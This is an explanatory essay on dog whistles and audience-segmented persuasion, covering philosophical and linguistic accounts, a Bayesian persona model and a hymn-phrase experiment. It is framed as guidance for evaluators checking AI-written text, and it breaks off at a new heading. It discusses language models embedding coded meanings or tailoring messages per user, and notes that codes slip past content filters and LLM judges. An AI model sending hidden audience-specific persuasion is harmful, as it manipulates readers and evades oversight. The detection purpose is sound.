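# Detecting Coded and Audience-Specific Persuasion Written by AI

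## What coded messages and audience-specific messages are

In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. To most listeners, this was ordinary uplifting rhetoric, but people who had grown up in evangelical churches knew the phrase from an 1899 hymn by Lewis Jones, whose refrain places that power "in the precious blood of the Lamb". Linguist Mark Liberman quotes the hymn alongside the speech in his 2021 Language Log post *Non-toxic dog whistles?* He had read and heard Bush's addresses more than once without noticing the allusion.

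The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, suggests two ways the churchgoers could have understood the phrase. A listener could have translated it as a reference to the power of Christ in the American people. Or she could simply have noticed that the president talked like people in her church, and concluded that he was one of them. When Saul presented the paper in the United States, some Christians told her that the translation was exactly right, and others said that it would be heretical.

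A *double-coded message* like this one is a text meant to carry a second meaning that only some of its readers recover. Every reader understands the *surface meaning*, here a compliment to the public. Only readers with the necessary background knowledge, the *in-group*, also understand the *coded meaning*. The remaining readers are the *out-group*. Because the surface meaning makes sense by itself, the speaker can claim to have intended nothing more, and this *deniability* is a large part of what makes the device useful. According to Saul, Bush needed votes from both fundamentalist Christians and people whom fundamentalist Christianity made nervous.

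He could instead have reached the same two audiences with separate letters. His campaign might have mailed one full of scripture to church members and one about school budgets to everyone else. This is *audience-segmented messaging*, which means sending different texts to different groups on behalf of one sender, and neither letter would need to contain code. In a 1981 congressional race in Mississippi, the Democratic candidate, Wayne Dowdy, aimed his support for the Voting Rights Act narrowly at black voters. The tactic drew wider attention only late in the campaign, too late to make it fail.

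The two forms are hard to detect for different reasons. Everyone can see the full text of a double-coded message, but understanding its coded meaning takes background knowledge. Segmented messages can each be plain, so detecting the differences between them requires obtaining more than one. A persuader can also combine the two forms by putting a coded phrase into a letter that only some people receive. Enciphered text differs from both because reading it takes a key, whereas a community understands its own coded language through knowledge its members already share.

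Sociologists have a broader word, multivocality, for actions that people with different perspectives can each interpret coherently. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) uses it to explain the power of the Florentine banker Cosimo de' Medici. According to one early account, his replies were sometimes obscure enough to "bear a double sense". He seems to have wanted to keep his options open more than to send a hidden message to anyone in particular.

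### The term "dog whistle"

A dog whistle sounds at a pitch that dogs can hear and people cannot. The comparison with political speech goes back at least to 1947, when a book on American economic history described a speech by Franklin Roosevelt as pitched so that the "sensitive farm ear" would catch it while the unsympathetic East heard nothing. Merriam-Webster's *What's the Political Meaning of 'Dog Whistle'?* treats this as a simile and dates the figurative term itself to the 1990s. Saul traces the term to a 1988 remark about opinion polls by Richard Morin of the *Washington Post*. Small changes in the wording of a question sometimes produced very different answers because respondents heard something in it that the researchers had missed. Pollsters called this the dog whistle effect, though the researchers had not intended to send a hidden message.

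When people began using "dog whistle" as a political term, they used it to accuse speakers of sending a coded message on purpose. The earliest examples in Word Histories' *meaning and origin of the political term 'dog whistle'* (2023) are Canadian. In October 1995 Jim Coyle of the *Ottawa Citizen* wrote that "special interest", as used by Ontario's premier Mike Harris, was an "all-purpose dog-whistle" for people fed up with feminists and minorities, among others. Two years later the Australian senator Cheryl Kernot told a Jewish community organisation in New South Wales that Prime Minister John Howard and the politician Pauline Hanson were both "good dog-whistlers". She said their attacks on multiculturalism, native title and immigration used words that seemed innocuous to send a message that racists responded to.

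Howard's critics used the term often. The news site Crikey later described his line from the 2001 election, "we decide who comes to this country", as a bland statement of fact that took on a new resonance after the September 11 attacks, in a campaign dominated by refugees at sea. *Under the Radar*, which Josh Fear wrote for the think tank the Australia Institute, defined dog-whistle politics as sending coded or implicit messages to chosen voters "while keeping others in the dark".

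A writer in The Spectator (2005) recalled having the term "dog whistle" explained to him and then using it in *The Times* in October 2003. He wrote, with some admiration, that one senior Conservative, Oliver Letwin, was dog-whistling to social liberals while another, Michael Howard, dog-whistled to the traditional right, and that the combination could be formidable. *Dog-whistle politics* (Quinion, 2005) credits the term's appearance in the British election of spring 2005 to Lynton Crosby, a strategist who had run four campaigns for John Howard and now worked for Michael Howard, by then the Conservative leader. The same year, *The Economist* defined a dog whistle as a message "only fully audible to those at whom it is directly aimed". By that definition, the Conservative slogan "Are you thinking what we're thinking?" worked poorly as a dog whistle, because people were soon debating its possible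 meanings in public.

People now use "dog whistle" mostly as an accusation. Dictionaries define it as an expression with a further meaning for a target audience, but Liberman looked through a morning's news stories and concluded that this definition misses how people use the term. People who call something a dog whistle think its further meaning is shameful. Outsiders often understand that meaning, but the speaker can still deny it. Liberman would not call Bush's hymn line a dog whistle in this sense. A reader commenting on his post suggested that the usage shifted because critics can only denounce the dog whistles they notice, so the term gradually came to refer to those. If that is right, any public list of dog whistles over-represents those that failed to stay hidden, which makes it a poor starting point for finding the others.

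"Double-coded message" is the broad term, which includes the jokes for parents that Saul found in her son's Bugs Bunny cartoons (one alluded to *Last Tango in Paris*) and the hints that writers slip past censors. A *dog whistle* is a double-coded political expression whose second meaning would lose the speaker support if everyone heard it. Whether Bush's phrase qualifies depends on whether openly religious language would have lost him votes, which a political scientist later tested with the phrase itself. *Dog-whistling and democracy* similarly separates the technique from its content, and argues that dog-whistling need not be racist or even verbal.

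### Saul's four kinds

Saul sorts dog whistles by two distinctions. The first is between *overt* and *covert* dog whistles. An overt dog whistle sends a message that its intended audience consciously understands but everyone else misses. A covert dog whistle influences people without their noticing. Saul later switched to the clearer terms "overt code" and "covert effect" in *Dogwhistles*, a 2024 post published by Oxford University Press. The second distinction is between intentional and unintentional dog whistles.

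Her overt, intentional cases include Bush's repeated statements that he opposed *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no black person could be an American citizen. This baffled many viewers, who took it for granted that a modern president opposed slavery. Opponents of abortion heard an assurance that he also thought *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established abortion rights, was wrong and should be overturned, because commentators on their side constantly compared the two cases.

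Saul uses a made-up example to illustrate an overt whistle that nobody intends. A left-wing candidate hears an opponent denounce *Dred Scott*, worries that silence might look like support for slavery, and starts denouncing it too. Anti-abortion voters then hear a false signal that the candidate never meant to send.

The standard example of a covert, intentional whistle is the Willie Horton advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. The advertisement attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a Massachusetts programme that let prisoners out on furlough. It told the story of Horton, a black prisoner who attacked a couple in their home while on furlough, and showed his photograph, but it never mentioned race. According to the political psychologist Tali Mendelberg, whose research Saul relies on, exposure to it made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush,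 and this link began to weaken once Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist.

The covert, unintentional dogwhistles came from news programmes. The advertisement ran only briefly and in a small area, but reporters and producers replayed it repeatedly in stories about crime or negative campaigning. Saul sees no reason to think that most of them meant to stir up racial feeling. She calls these replays "amplifier dogwhistles" and thinks they were important to the original's success.

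The idea of a second meaning does not fit covert whistles well. On Saul's account, the Horton advertisement made viewers' existing attitudes influence a choice that those attitudes might not otherwise have affected. It did this without conveying any particular proposition, and it worked less well once viewers started thinking about race. An evaluator who asks readers what a text means can therefore catch the *Dred Scott* remark, provided some of the readers come from the anti-abortion movement. The evaluator would probably miss the Horton advertisement this way, whoever the readers were. Catching it requires comparing what people decide after seeing it with what similar people decide after seeing something else. Linguists have since developed formal models of coded meaning, which have to account for both kinds of message.

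### Language models as writers and readers

People wrote all these messages. A *language model* is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of existing writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. That writing can include sermons, stump speeches and forum posts that contain coded language. *Post-training* adjusts the numbers further to turn this predictor into an assistant. Developers use example answers and scores for good and bad replies to make the model follow instructions, keep to a certain manner and refuse some requests. *Prompting* means giving the model text at the moment of use, without changing its numbers. This text, the prompt, can include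 a request, standing instructions from the company whose product contains the model, and facts about the user. An *LLM judge* (LLM is short for large language model) is a language model that an evaluator uses to score another model's outputs against a set of criteria.

An AI system could in principle produce either form of messaging. A user can ask for a speech containing a phrase that only one community will recognise. An assistant that talks to millions of people one at a time can already tailor its message to each of them, like a campaign that writes a separate letter to every voter, even if nobody planned it that way. AI judges make it practical to check output on this scale, but they have blind spots. If a code arose on a small forum after the judge's training ended, the judge may well score the text as an outsider would. Prompting the judge to look for codes can cause the opposite error,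 where it finds sinister meanings in innocent sentences.

### What an evaluator has to establish

An evaluator who suspects a piece of model output has to determine whether the text carries a second meaning, for whom, and whether the model or its user put it there.

A familiar term is not enough to show that a message has a second meaning. White supremacists write "88" for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but as Saul points out in her 2024 post, an 88 on a sweatshirt may be the year its owner graduated. The name of the financier George Soros is a common antisemitic dog whistle, but people also have ordinary reasons to discuss his activities. The evaluator therefore has to rely mostly on context. Segmented messages may have no second meaning, so the evaluator has to show instead that the texts differ in what they assert or promise, since a friendlier tone for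 one group is weak evidence.

Even experts can misjudge what an audience will recognise. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn posted a message online supporting an artist whose mural was facing removal. The mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a classic antisemitic image. When the message became a controversy in 2018, Saul at first thought that nobody could have missed the imagery. She then found that very many of her friends in Britain had not recognised it and were sceptical when she pointed it out. She ended up unsure whether Corbyn had recognised it either. An evaluator can also recognise or miss a reference without knowing that other readers differ, so it is worth testing a text on more than one kind of reader.

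An author's word does little to settle who put the meaning in a phrase like Bush's. His chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, told journalists in December 2004 that reporters had called him to ask where the code words were. "They're not code words; they're our culture," he said, according to the transcript published as Pew Research Center's *Religion, Rhetoric, and the Presidency*. He likened the hymn to a line of T. S. Eliot he had used in another speech, and denied that any of it was a strategy. He may well have been sincere, but a speechwriter who had planted a code would have given much the same answer.

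With a language model, there is no speechwriter to ask about a phrase, and "intention" may not be the right word for whatever produces the model's wording. But an evaluator can run the model again without the user's instructions. If the phrase disappears, the user is the likelier source. If it keeps appearing in response to neutral requests, it more likely comes from the model and its training. Even then, the case may resemble Saul's unintentional ones, with the model reproducing a phrase that was common in its training text.

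## How one message can mean different things to different listeners

On a radio programme in March 2014, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular, of men not working". His colleague Barbara Lee called this a thinly veiled racial attack and said that "inner city" was a code word for "black". Ryan answered that he was talking about where poverty exists and that race had nothing to do with it.

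Lee and Ryan both knew that an inner city is a poor, crowded district near the middle of a town. That definition doesn't include race, so "black" must have come from somewhere else. Philosophers and linguists have variously traced it to the phrase's own meaning, the listener's beliefs, the listener's guess about why Ryan chose those words, and the listener's picture of the kind of person who talks like that. The evidence an evaluator would look for depends on which explanation is right.

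### A second meaning inside the word

In *Code words in political discourse*, Khoo (2017) argues against the simplest explanation, that "inner city" is ambiguous in the way that "funny" can mean either amusing or strange. If we call Smith a funny man who is not humorous, listeners take "funny" to mean strange. If "inner city" could likewise mean "poor and African American", we could call a man an inner city pastor even if he comes from the suburbs and lives and works there, but to Khoo this sounds like a contradiction.

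The philosopher Jason Stanley offered a subtler version in *How Propaganda Works* (2015), in which a word has one meaning in the foreground and another in the background. For example, someone who says "John stopped smoking" asserts that John does not smoke now and takes for granted that he once did. The reply "No, he didn't" denies only that he stopped. To dispute that he ever smoked, a listener has to interrupt with something like "Hold on, John never smoked in the first place!" Stanley's example of a political code is "welfare". The word refers to a government programme, but he argued that in the background it also conveys by convention that black people are lazy, and that listeners who want to keep the conversation moving tend to let this pass.

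Speakers can usually deny that they meant the coded message in a dog whistle, but they cannot deny what a word means by convention. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, shows the difference with two conversations. In one, a man calls Angela Merkel a "kraut" and someone asks what he has against Germans. He cannot sensibly reply that he has nothing against Germans and ask why anyone would think so, because contempt is part of what the slur means. In the other, a man says that an acquaintance is on welfare, and when someone asks what he has against social programmes, he can coherently give the same reply.

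The welfare conversation tests for hostility to social programmes, but Stanley's claim was about race. Khoo's version of the argument addresses race more directly. The sentence "Food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white" may be false, but it does not contradict itself, whereas "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" does. There is still no contradiction when Khoo adds that none of the families are lazy or violent, which denies the background meaning Stanley had proposed for "inner city". Stanley could answer that nobody has yet found the right background meaning. Khoo doubts that anyone will, because it would have to be about African Americans to explain the phrase's effects, and a speaker could deny that without contradiction too.

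All these verdicts rest on the authors' own sense of what sounds contradictory. Khoo admits in a footnote that the intuitions that matter are those of the people who respond to the code, and he assumes they speak the same English as him.

McCready's other argument is that a listener can know a coded word without knowing the code. Anyone who knows what "kraut" means knows that it is derogatory, but many people use "welfare" correctly all their lives without picking up the racial association, and a dog whistle depends on such people. One possible reply is that insiders and outsiders speak slightly different dialects, and the second meaning is conventional in the insiders' dialect. McCready objects that insiders would then use the coded word among themselves as ordinary vocabulary, even though nobody needs a dog whistle when the whole audience is friendly.

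This objection is weak for some of the best-known examples. Evangelicals sing about "wonder-working power" in church, with no outsiders to hide from, and McCready herself remarks that *Dred Scott* is how opponents of abortion talk about the issue. Even a friendly audience may prefer a code. In *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction*, Breitholtz and Cooper (2021) point out that a listener may privately welcome a racist conclusion but not want to be made to acknowledge it. Indirect wording lets both sides avoid saying it openly, much as a guest who wants the toilet asks where to wash their hands.

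Quaranto's *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* develops something close to the dialect reply. On her account, covert code requires two practices of using the same expression in the same settings, one known to every competent speaker and another known only to some. For example, gay speakers could once identify themselves to each other as a "friend of Dorothy" in front of people who heard only an innocent remark. Because the practices belong to communities, a politician who naively repeats a talking point about "law and order" can send the coded message without intending it. Speakers can also deny sending a coded message, since they can always claim to have followed the practice that everyone knows.

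If Stanley were entirely right, an evaluator could compile a dictionary of coded words and flag every occurrence, whoever the author was. On Quaranto's version, the evaluator would need to read what a particular community writes, find expressions that regularly have an extra use there, and then decide which of the two practices a given text belongs to.

### A conclusion that listeners draw from their own beliefs

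Khoo thinks that code words "are not code for anything", and that listeners instead draw inferences from what they already believe. Suppose a politician says that a food stamp programme will mainly benefit people in the inner city. A listener who already believes that poor African Americans make up most of the inner city's population concludes that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans. In Khoo's general form, someone says that x is C, and the audience, already believing that whatever is C is also R, infers that x is R.

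The same thing happens with "illegal immigrant". In a 2012 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the citizens of Arizona felt under siege from large numbers of illegal immigrants. Readers who think most illegal immigrants come from Latin America will take the sentence to be about Latin Americans, even though the phrase does not mean "Latin American" and can also describe a Canadian.

This account easily explains deniability, because the speaker really did say nothing about race. A voter who opposes food stamps after hearing the speech has deniability too, since she can give cost as her reason, perhaps even to herself. The account also does not require the speaker to know what the audience believes, or the audience to notice that it is drawing a conclusion, so it fits well with the messages Saul calls covert, which work only while people are unaware of them. In her 2024 post for Oxford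 University Press, she adds the "Breaking Point" billboard from the Brexit campaign, which showed a crowd of people and did not mention race. The designers had carefully covered the one white face in the photograph. The billboard needed no coded word because viewers could connect the crowd with their own racial attitudes.

Khoo's account has difficulty explaining why wording matters. If listeners draw the inference from their beliefs about certain neighbourhoods, any other name for those neighbourhoods should trigger it. But McCready observes that "downtown neighborhoods" does not have the same effect as "inner city", nor "assistance to the poor" the same effect as "welfare".

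Khoo anticipated this, and points out that people can believe something about a place when they think of it in one way but not when they think of it in another. He borrows the example of Andy, who treats London's Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south when he goes by train. In the same way, people might think of a district as mostly African American when it is called the "inner city" but not when it is called a "densely populated urban area". Breitholtz and Cooper make a similar point using a formal theory of meaning in which two descriptions can fit exactly the same situations and still differ in meaning, so the same glass can please a person who thinks of it as half full and disappoint her when she thinks of it as half empty.

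They also doubt that substitution always fails. A young black woman told the television programme *Last Week Tonight* that her manager at a clothes shop had called her hair "a little too urban and unkempt" for the company's image. "Urban" is close in meaning to "inner city", and here it very probably meant "black".

The "urban" case shows that a code can spread to a related word, but nobody has claimed that it spreads to every related word. The reply about Andy saves the theory but creates a problem for it. To predict which wording will call up which belief, we would have to know how people have used each phrase in the past, and relying on past use is much like relying on the convention that Khoo set out to do without.

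Khoo also considers a rival explanation, that the words "inner city" might bring race to mind by association, without any inference. If so, a politician who quoted the phrase to condemn it as a dog whistle would stir up the same attitudes as one who used it. On the inference account, quoting the phrase should be harmless. Khoo thinks the evidence is too thin to decide between the two explanations, so it is unclear whether an evaluator should count quotations.

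An evaluator who follows Khoo has to study the audience's stereotypes as closely as the text. For each claim in a speech, she would ask what a person with a given stereotype would conclude from it. This could catch messages that contain no known code words, but it would also flag a great deal of innocent writing, because almost any sentence about immigration or poverty can lead a prejudiced reader to an ugly conclusion.

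### A guess about why the speaker said it

If a host asks "How was the food?" and a guest answers "The plates were beautiful," the host will understand that the guest didn't like the food, even though the guest never mentioned it. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning *conversational implicature*. The listener assumes that the speaker is trying to be helpful, notices that the literal answer is unhelpful, and works out what else the speaker could have meant.

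Saul suggests that Bush's remarks about *Dred Scott* may work like this. Everyone opposes the decision, so saying that he does too isn't relevant to the question he was asked. He must therefore be trying to convey something else, namely that he opposes abortion, like the other people who talk about *Dred Scott*. Saul offers this account tentatively, calling the details "a little bit murky". She also suggests that the remark may instead be an allusion that reminds informed listeners of arguments they have heard before.

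McCready thinks the wrong listeners would make the calculation. Those who do not know the code find the remark irrelevant, so they should be the ones searching for a hidden meaning, but a speaker using a code wants them to notice nothing. Listeners from the anti-abortion movement have no reason to search, because for them *Dred Scott* is an ordinary part of any discussion of abortion.

This objection is good but not quite decisive, because the last step of Saul's calculation requires knowing who else talks about *Dred Scott*. An outsider can notice that the remark is odd but get no further, as happened to the viewers who found it baffling. An insider can know how her own side talks and still realise that the remark would sound strange to everyone else. The allusion version avoids the problem because it does not require anyone to find the remark irrelevant.

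"Inner city" is harder to explain as an implicature. Listeners sometimes draw conclusions from a roundabout choice of words, as when someone says "made the car stop" instead of "stopped the car". They can do this because the two expressions mean the same thing. The plainer expression for Ryan's remark would have to be "African-American neighborhoods", but "inner city" does not mean that. McCready adds that even if it did, the listener would have to conclude that the plain wording was unsafe for Ryan to use in front of this audience, and none of Grice's principles of helpful conversation is about safety.

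Khoo objects that implicature depends on what the speaker intends listeners to infer, while listeners can draw the racial conclusion whether or not the politician intended it. An account based on intention would therefore miss Saul's own unintentional cases.

Based on Saul's suggestion, an evaluator could make a habit of looking for things that do not belong, such as an answer that doesn't address the question or a historical reference with no obvious purpose. *Dred Scott* stands out in this way, but "wonder-working power" does not.

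### A signal about who is speaking

People reveal a good deal about themselves by how they talk. Listeners can tell from a regional accent where a speaker probably grew up, whatever the speaker is talking about. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready argue that dog whistles reveal the speaker's *persona*, the kind of person they appear to be, but only to listeners who know which kinds of people use which phrases. They keep this view in their book *Signaling without Saying*, where they reject both slurs and ordinary implicature as models for dog whistles and treat dog whistles as mainly a matter of social meaning.

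An *identifying* dog whistle reveals only the speaker's persona. In 2016 Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate for president, answered a question about vaccines and homeopathy by criticising regulators tied to "big pharma". She said she thought vaccines worked, but people across the internet called her an anti-vaxxer. "Big pharma" just means large drug companies, but according to McCready the phrase is most common among people who distrust vaccines, so listeners familiar with their writing took her for one of them. McCready thinks Bush's hymn line probably worked in the same way, by marking him as an evangelical.

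An *enriching* dog whistle also changes what the sentence says. Everyone who heard Ryan understood him to mean districts inside cities. Some listeners first judged what kind of politician he was and then, because they knew how such politicians use the phrase, understood him to mean African American districts. The Swedish word *återvandring*, or "re-migration", seems to work in a similar way. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues explain in *Who leads?* (2025) that outsiders take it to mean immigrants returning home voluntarily, while insiders take it to mean deportation. Insiders may also disagree with each other about what a term means. "Globalist" can refer to Jews, opponents of nationalism or elites, depending on the listener.

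The persona account holds up well against the arguments about convention and substitution. Speakers can deny a persona because using the phrase is only evidence of it. A different mix of people uses "downtown neighborhoods" than uses "inner city", so the two phrases do not signal the same thing.

### How the persona model works

Henderson and McCready turned this idea into a mathematical model, building on work by the linguist Heather Burnett. In the model, a persona is a complete set of answers to the relevant questions. For Stein, the questions might be whether she is for or against vaccines and for or against corporations, which gives four personas. Saying "big pharma" rules out only the persona that favours both, so it is consistent with Stein's account of herself. In Burnett's model, everyone knows which personas fit which words. Henderson and McCready let listeners differ on this, which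 makes dog whistles possible.

When a listener hears message m, she revises her belief in each persona p by Bayes' rule:

P(p|m) ∝ P(p) × P(m|p)

P(p) is how probable she thought the persona was beforehand, and P(m|p) is how likely she thinks a person of that kind is to use the message. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so she multiplies the two for each persona and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

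Suppose a politician is talking to two people, and each starts with a probability of 0.2 that she holds a controversial view. She then uses a coded phrase. The savvy listener thinks that people with the view use the phrase with probability 0.6 and that other people use it with probability 0.05. By his estimate, the chance that she would hold the view and use the phrase was 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the chance that she would use the phrase without holding the view was 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. His probability that she holds the view therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75.

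The naive listener thinks that everyone uses the phrase with probability 0.1, whatever their views. He calculates 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2, so hearing the phrase doesn't change his estimate of her views.

Suppose the savvy listener shares the view and would give the politician 10 points of support if he were certain she held it, while the naive listener would take away 20. Each scales his reaction to how likely he thinks it is that she holds the view, and the politician adds the two reactions together.

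| What the politician does | Savvy listener's belief | Naive listener's belief | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing on the subject | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| States the view openly | 1 | 1 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Uses the coded phrase | 0.75 | 0.2 | 7.5 − 4 = +3.5 |
| Uses it after the naive listener learns the code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 − 15 = −7.5 |

The coded phrase scores 5.5 points better than silence no matter how much the naive listener dislikes the view, because the phrase does not change his belief. Whether it also scores better than open speech depends on how strongly he disapproves. By speaking in code, the politician loses 2.5 points that the savvy listener would have given her if certain of her view, but she avoids four fifths of the naive listener's disapproval. If that disapproval were 3 points instead of 20, she would do slightly better to speak openly.

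These sums include only the listeners' reactions. Henderson and McCready's formula also rewards the speaker for giving information about her persona and for presenting a persona she likes. McCready suggests that listeners tend to approve of people like themselves and may trust such a person even when they know she is often wrong on the facts. If so, an identifying dog whistle can win a speaker trust without conveying any new claim.

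In the model, listeners who know the code and dislike the view, such as Barbara Lee, reach 0.75 by the same arithmetic and subtract support. But Dénigot and Burnett (2020), in *Dogwhistles as Identity-based Interpretative Variation*, argue that such people are a problem for Henderson and McCready's treatment of enriched meanings. In the version they criticise, a listener can recover the racial meaning of "inner city" only if she believes that African Americans live in all such neighbourhoods, but politically informed opponents recover it without believing that. Dénigot and Burnett also object that the treatment needs a separate rule for every coded phrase, when a model like this is meant to derive such patterns from general principles.

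In one model, Ryan chooses between "African-American neighborhoods", "city centers" and "inner cities". A more conservative listener thinks it 60 per cent likely that Ryan is someone who means race by "inner cities", and a less conservative listener thinks it 40 per cent likely. After further reasoning about what he would want to say, the first listener gives the racial reading a probability of about 57 per cent and the second about 25 per cent. If Ryan had a single message for everyone, he would choose "inner cities" 27 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on which listener's picture of him is right. If he wanted the two listeners to interpret him differently, he would choose it about 75 per cent of the time. An opponent who suspects him of this and hears the phrase becomes 81 per cent sure that he wanted the conservative listener to hear a reference to race and the other listener not to.

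Dénigot and Burnett chose the inputs behind these percentages to illustrate the model, so the percentages don't measure how often real politicians do this. In the model, whatever the exact figures, an ambiguous phrase always does worse than a plain one if the speaker has no reason to want the two audiences to understand different things. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a text has two audiences who would react differently to the coded meaning. A supposed dog whistle in a newsletter that only supporters read needs another explanation, such as Breitholtz and Cooper's point about listeners who want deniability for themselves.

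The persona model also gives an evaluator a ratio to measure, which is how much more likely people with a view are than others to use a phrase. In the worked example, the savvy listener thinks they are twelve times as likely. An evaluator could estimate this ratio by comparing how often the phrase appears in one community's writing and in everyone else's. The phrase's effect also depends on how likely the listener already thought it was that the speaker held the view. If the savvy listener had started at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same phrase would have brought him only to about 0.2. When a language model wrote the text, it may be unclear what a starting probability about the "speaker" refers to, but readers who think a person wrote it would update in the same way.

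### Why dog whistles wear out

The last row of the table shows a dog whistle that has failed. In *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (2024), Asad Sayeed and colleagues describe how phrases come to fail this way, using two terms from medical testing. *Sensitivity* is how reliably the in-group catches the coded meaning, and *specificity* is how reliably the out-group misses it. If 90 of 100 insiders and 5 of 100 outsiders catch the coded meaning of a phrase, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.95. The benefit to the speaker depends on both, and on how deniable the coded meaning is.

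In the worked example, each insider who catches the phrase adds 5.5 points to the politician's payoff, compared with silence, and each outsider who catches it subtracts 11. With equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, the politician gains from using the phrase as long as the share of insiders who catch it is more than twice the share of outsiders who do. The example easily meets this condition, since 90 per cent of insiders and 5 per cent of outsiders catch the phrase. If 60 per cent of outsiders learn the code, the politician would do better to keep quiet.

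Sayeed and colleagues use these quantities to describe an idealised life cycle. A new phrase has high specificity but low sensitivity because hardly anyone knows the code. It becomes more useful as the in-group learns it, but wider use also gives outsiders more chances to work out what it means, and some of those outsiders are hostile and will tell others. A dog whistle therefore works only if some people understand it, and fails once everyone understands it well enough to act on it. The University of Gothenburg's *GRIPES* project, which studies dog whistles with computational methods and opinion research, calls this condition "adversarial vagueness".

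Breitholtz and Cooper give a speaker an average reward of 1 for getting the intended message to each of two listeners, an insider and an outsider. The average falls to 0.5 if the outsider also realises what the insider is hearing. They concede that this is too simple, since the consequences of discovery could range from mild embarrassment to the end of a career.

They also think that a phrase can stay in use after its second meaning stops being secret. As more people learn that meaning, it can become a fixed part of the word, which is how some ordinary words became slurs. Stanley's description would then be correct, and a speaker who denied the meaning would sound as absurd as the man with nothing against Germans. The accounts may therefore disagree partly because they describe phrases of different ages. McCready's conversation test could help an evaluator judge how far a particular phrase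 has changed in this way.

Politicians still say "inner city", decades after journalists and political scientists identified it as a code. A possible reason, based on the table, is that a politician loses fewer points for using the phrase (7.5) than for saying the same thing openly (10), even when both listeners know the code. This fits Mark Liberman's point on Language Log that a code can be useful even when outsiders understand it. But deniability alone does not identify a dog whistle. *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* (Fus-Holmedal, 2025) also finds it in generic stereotypes and in racial figleaves, which are remarks such as "I'm not a racist, but" that cover for an openly offensive one.

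Automated content filters, like human outsiders, can miss a coded meaning. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) describes people using dog whistles to get past these filters as well as to avoid political trouble. Once a filter blocks a phrase, people who use it have a reason to invent another. Evaluators therefore need to know when a text was written as well as who was likely to read it, because a coded meaning that was once secret may become common knowledge within a few years.

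## Experiments on whether coded appeals persuade

The persona model predicts that a coded phrase will please insiders and leave outsiders indifferent, while saying the same thing openly will put outsiders off. In 2006 a political scientist began testing this prediction on real audiences with Bush's phrase "wonder-working power", and published the results in 2015. Many more experiments deal with race, but most of them measure whether a coded message makes people's existing racial attitudes influence their political opinions more strongly, rather than whether it persuades them.

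### A hymn phrase and two audiences

Participants watched a video of Mike Reynolds, a fictional candidate for Congress, giving a short speech based on Bush's. Reynolds praised Americans who visit prisoners, shelter battered women and keep lonely old people company, and said that such work sometimes deserves federal help. Only his last sentence varied. In the coded version, he said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness and idealism of the American people. In another version the sentence was openly religious, and in the control it had no religious content. Bush's sentence had also mentioned the people's "faith", but the researcher cut that word from every version to keep the control secular.

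The in-group participants were Pentecostals from the panel of the survey company Knowledge Networks. The company invited 1,046 people and 726 completed the survey, but only 482 of those qualified and could see the video. Because 80 of them had come from the wrong sample by mistake, 402 were left.

The design depends on Pentecostals knowing the hymn. Callers who claimed to be working on a school project rang ten Pentecostal churches and asked whoever picked up about three hymns. Five churches took part, and the respondent at each knew "There Is Power in the Blood". Their familiarity with the other two hymns varied, so they probably weren't saying yes just to be agreeable. The survey also asked participants whether they had heard the phrase before. Of those who had, the vast majority said they knew it from church or from a hymn, and nobody mentioned Bush.

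The main analysis left out Pentecostals who did not recognise the phrase. A second experiment used a religiously diverse national sample of 783 people, and its main analysis focused on those for whom the phrase had no religious meaning. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, their first impression of Reynolds and how likely they were to vote for him.

| Audience and question | No religious content | Coded | Openly religious |
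|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals, first impression | 3.47 | 3.94 | 3.73 |
| Pentecostals, likelihood of voting for him | 3.27 | 3.51 | 3.42 |
| General sample, first impression | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| General sample, likelihood of voting for him | 3.35 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

Pentecostals formed a clearly better impression of Reynolds when he used the hymn phrase "wonder-working power", and they liked that version at least as much as the openly religious one. The general sample hardly reacted to the phrase but rated him lower when he was openly religious. The phrase is therefore a dog whistle in the sense used here, because an openly religious appeal would have lost Reynolds support.

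Reynolds lost that support among people who think politicians talk too much about religion. In the general sample, the effect of the different versions on votes depended strongly on this view. Fewer than 3 per cent of the Pentecostals held it, and 85 per cent wanted politicians to talk about religion more. Sharing a broad religious identity with the candidate mattered less, since the openly religious version did not do detectably better among Protestants than among others.

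Among Pentecostals, the evidence that the phrase wins votes is weaker than the evidence that it makes a good impression. If the versions had no effect, differences in voting as large as those in the table would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time among Pentecostals who recognised the phrase. That figure rises to 14 per cent when all Pentecostals are included, although the effect on first impressions remains significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The full group is closer to a campaign's actual audience, which would include churchgoers who have forgotten the hymn. In the general sample, including everyone leaves the effect on voting statistically significant but makes the effect on first impressions marginal.

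The coded phrase may also have made outsiders slightly less likely to vote for Reynolds. Their likelihood of voting for him was 3.21 after the coded version and 3.35 after the control. The published tests compare all three versions at once, so they do not show whether this small difference is more than chance. The study also tested only one phrase from one speech by one invented candidate.

### What racial priming means

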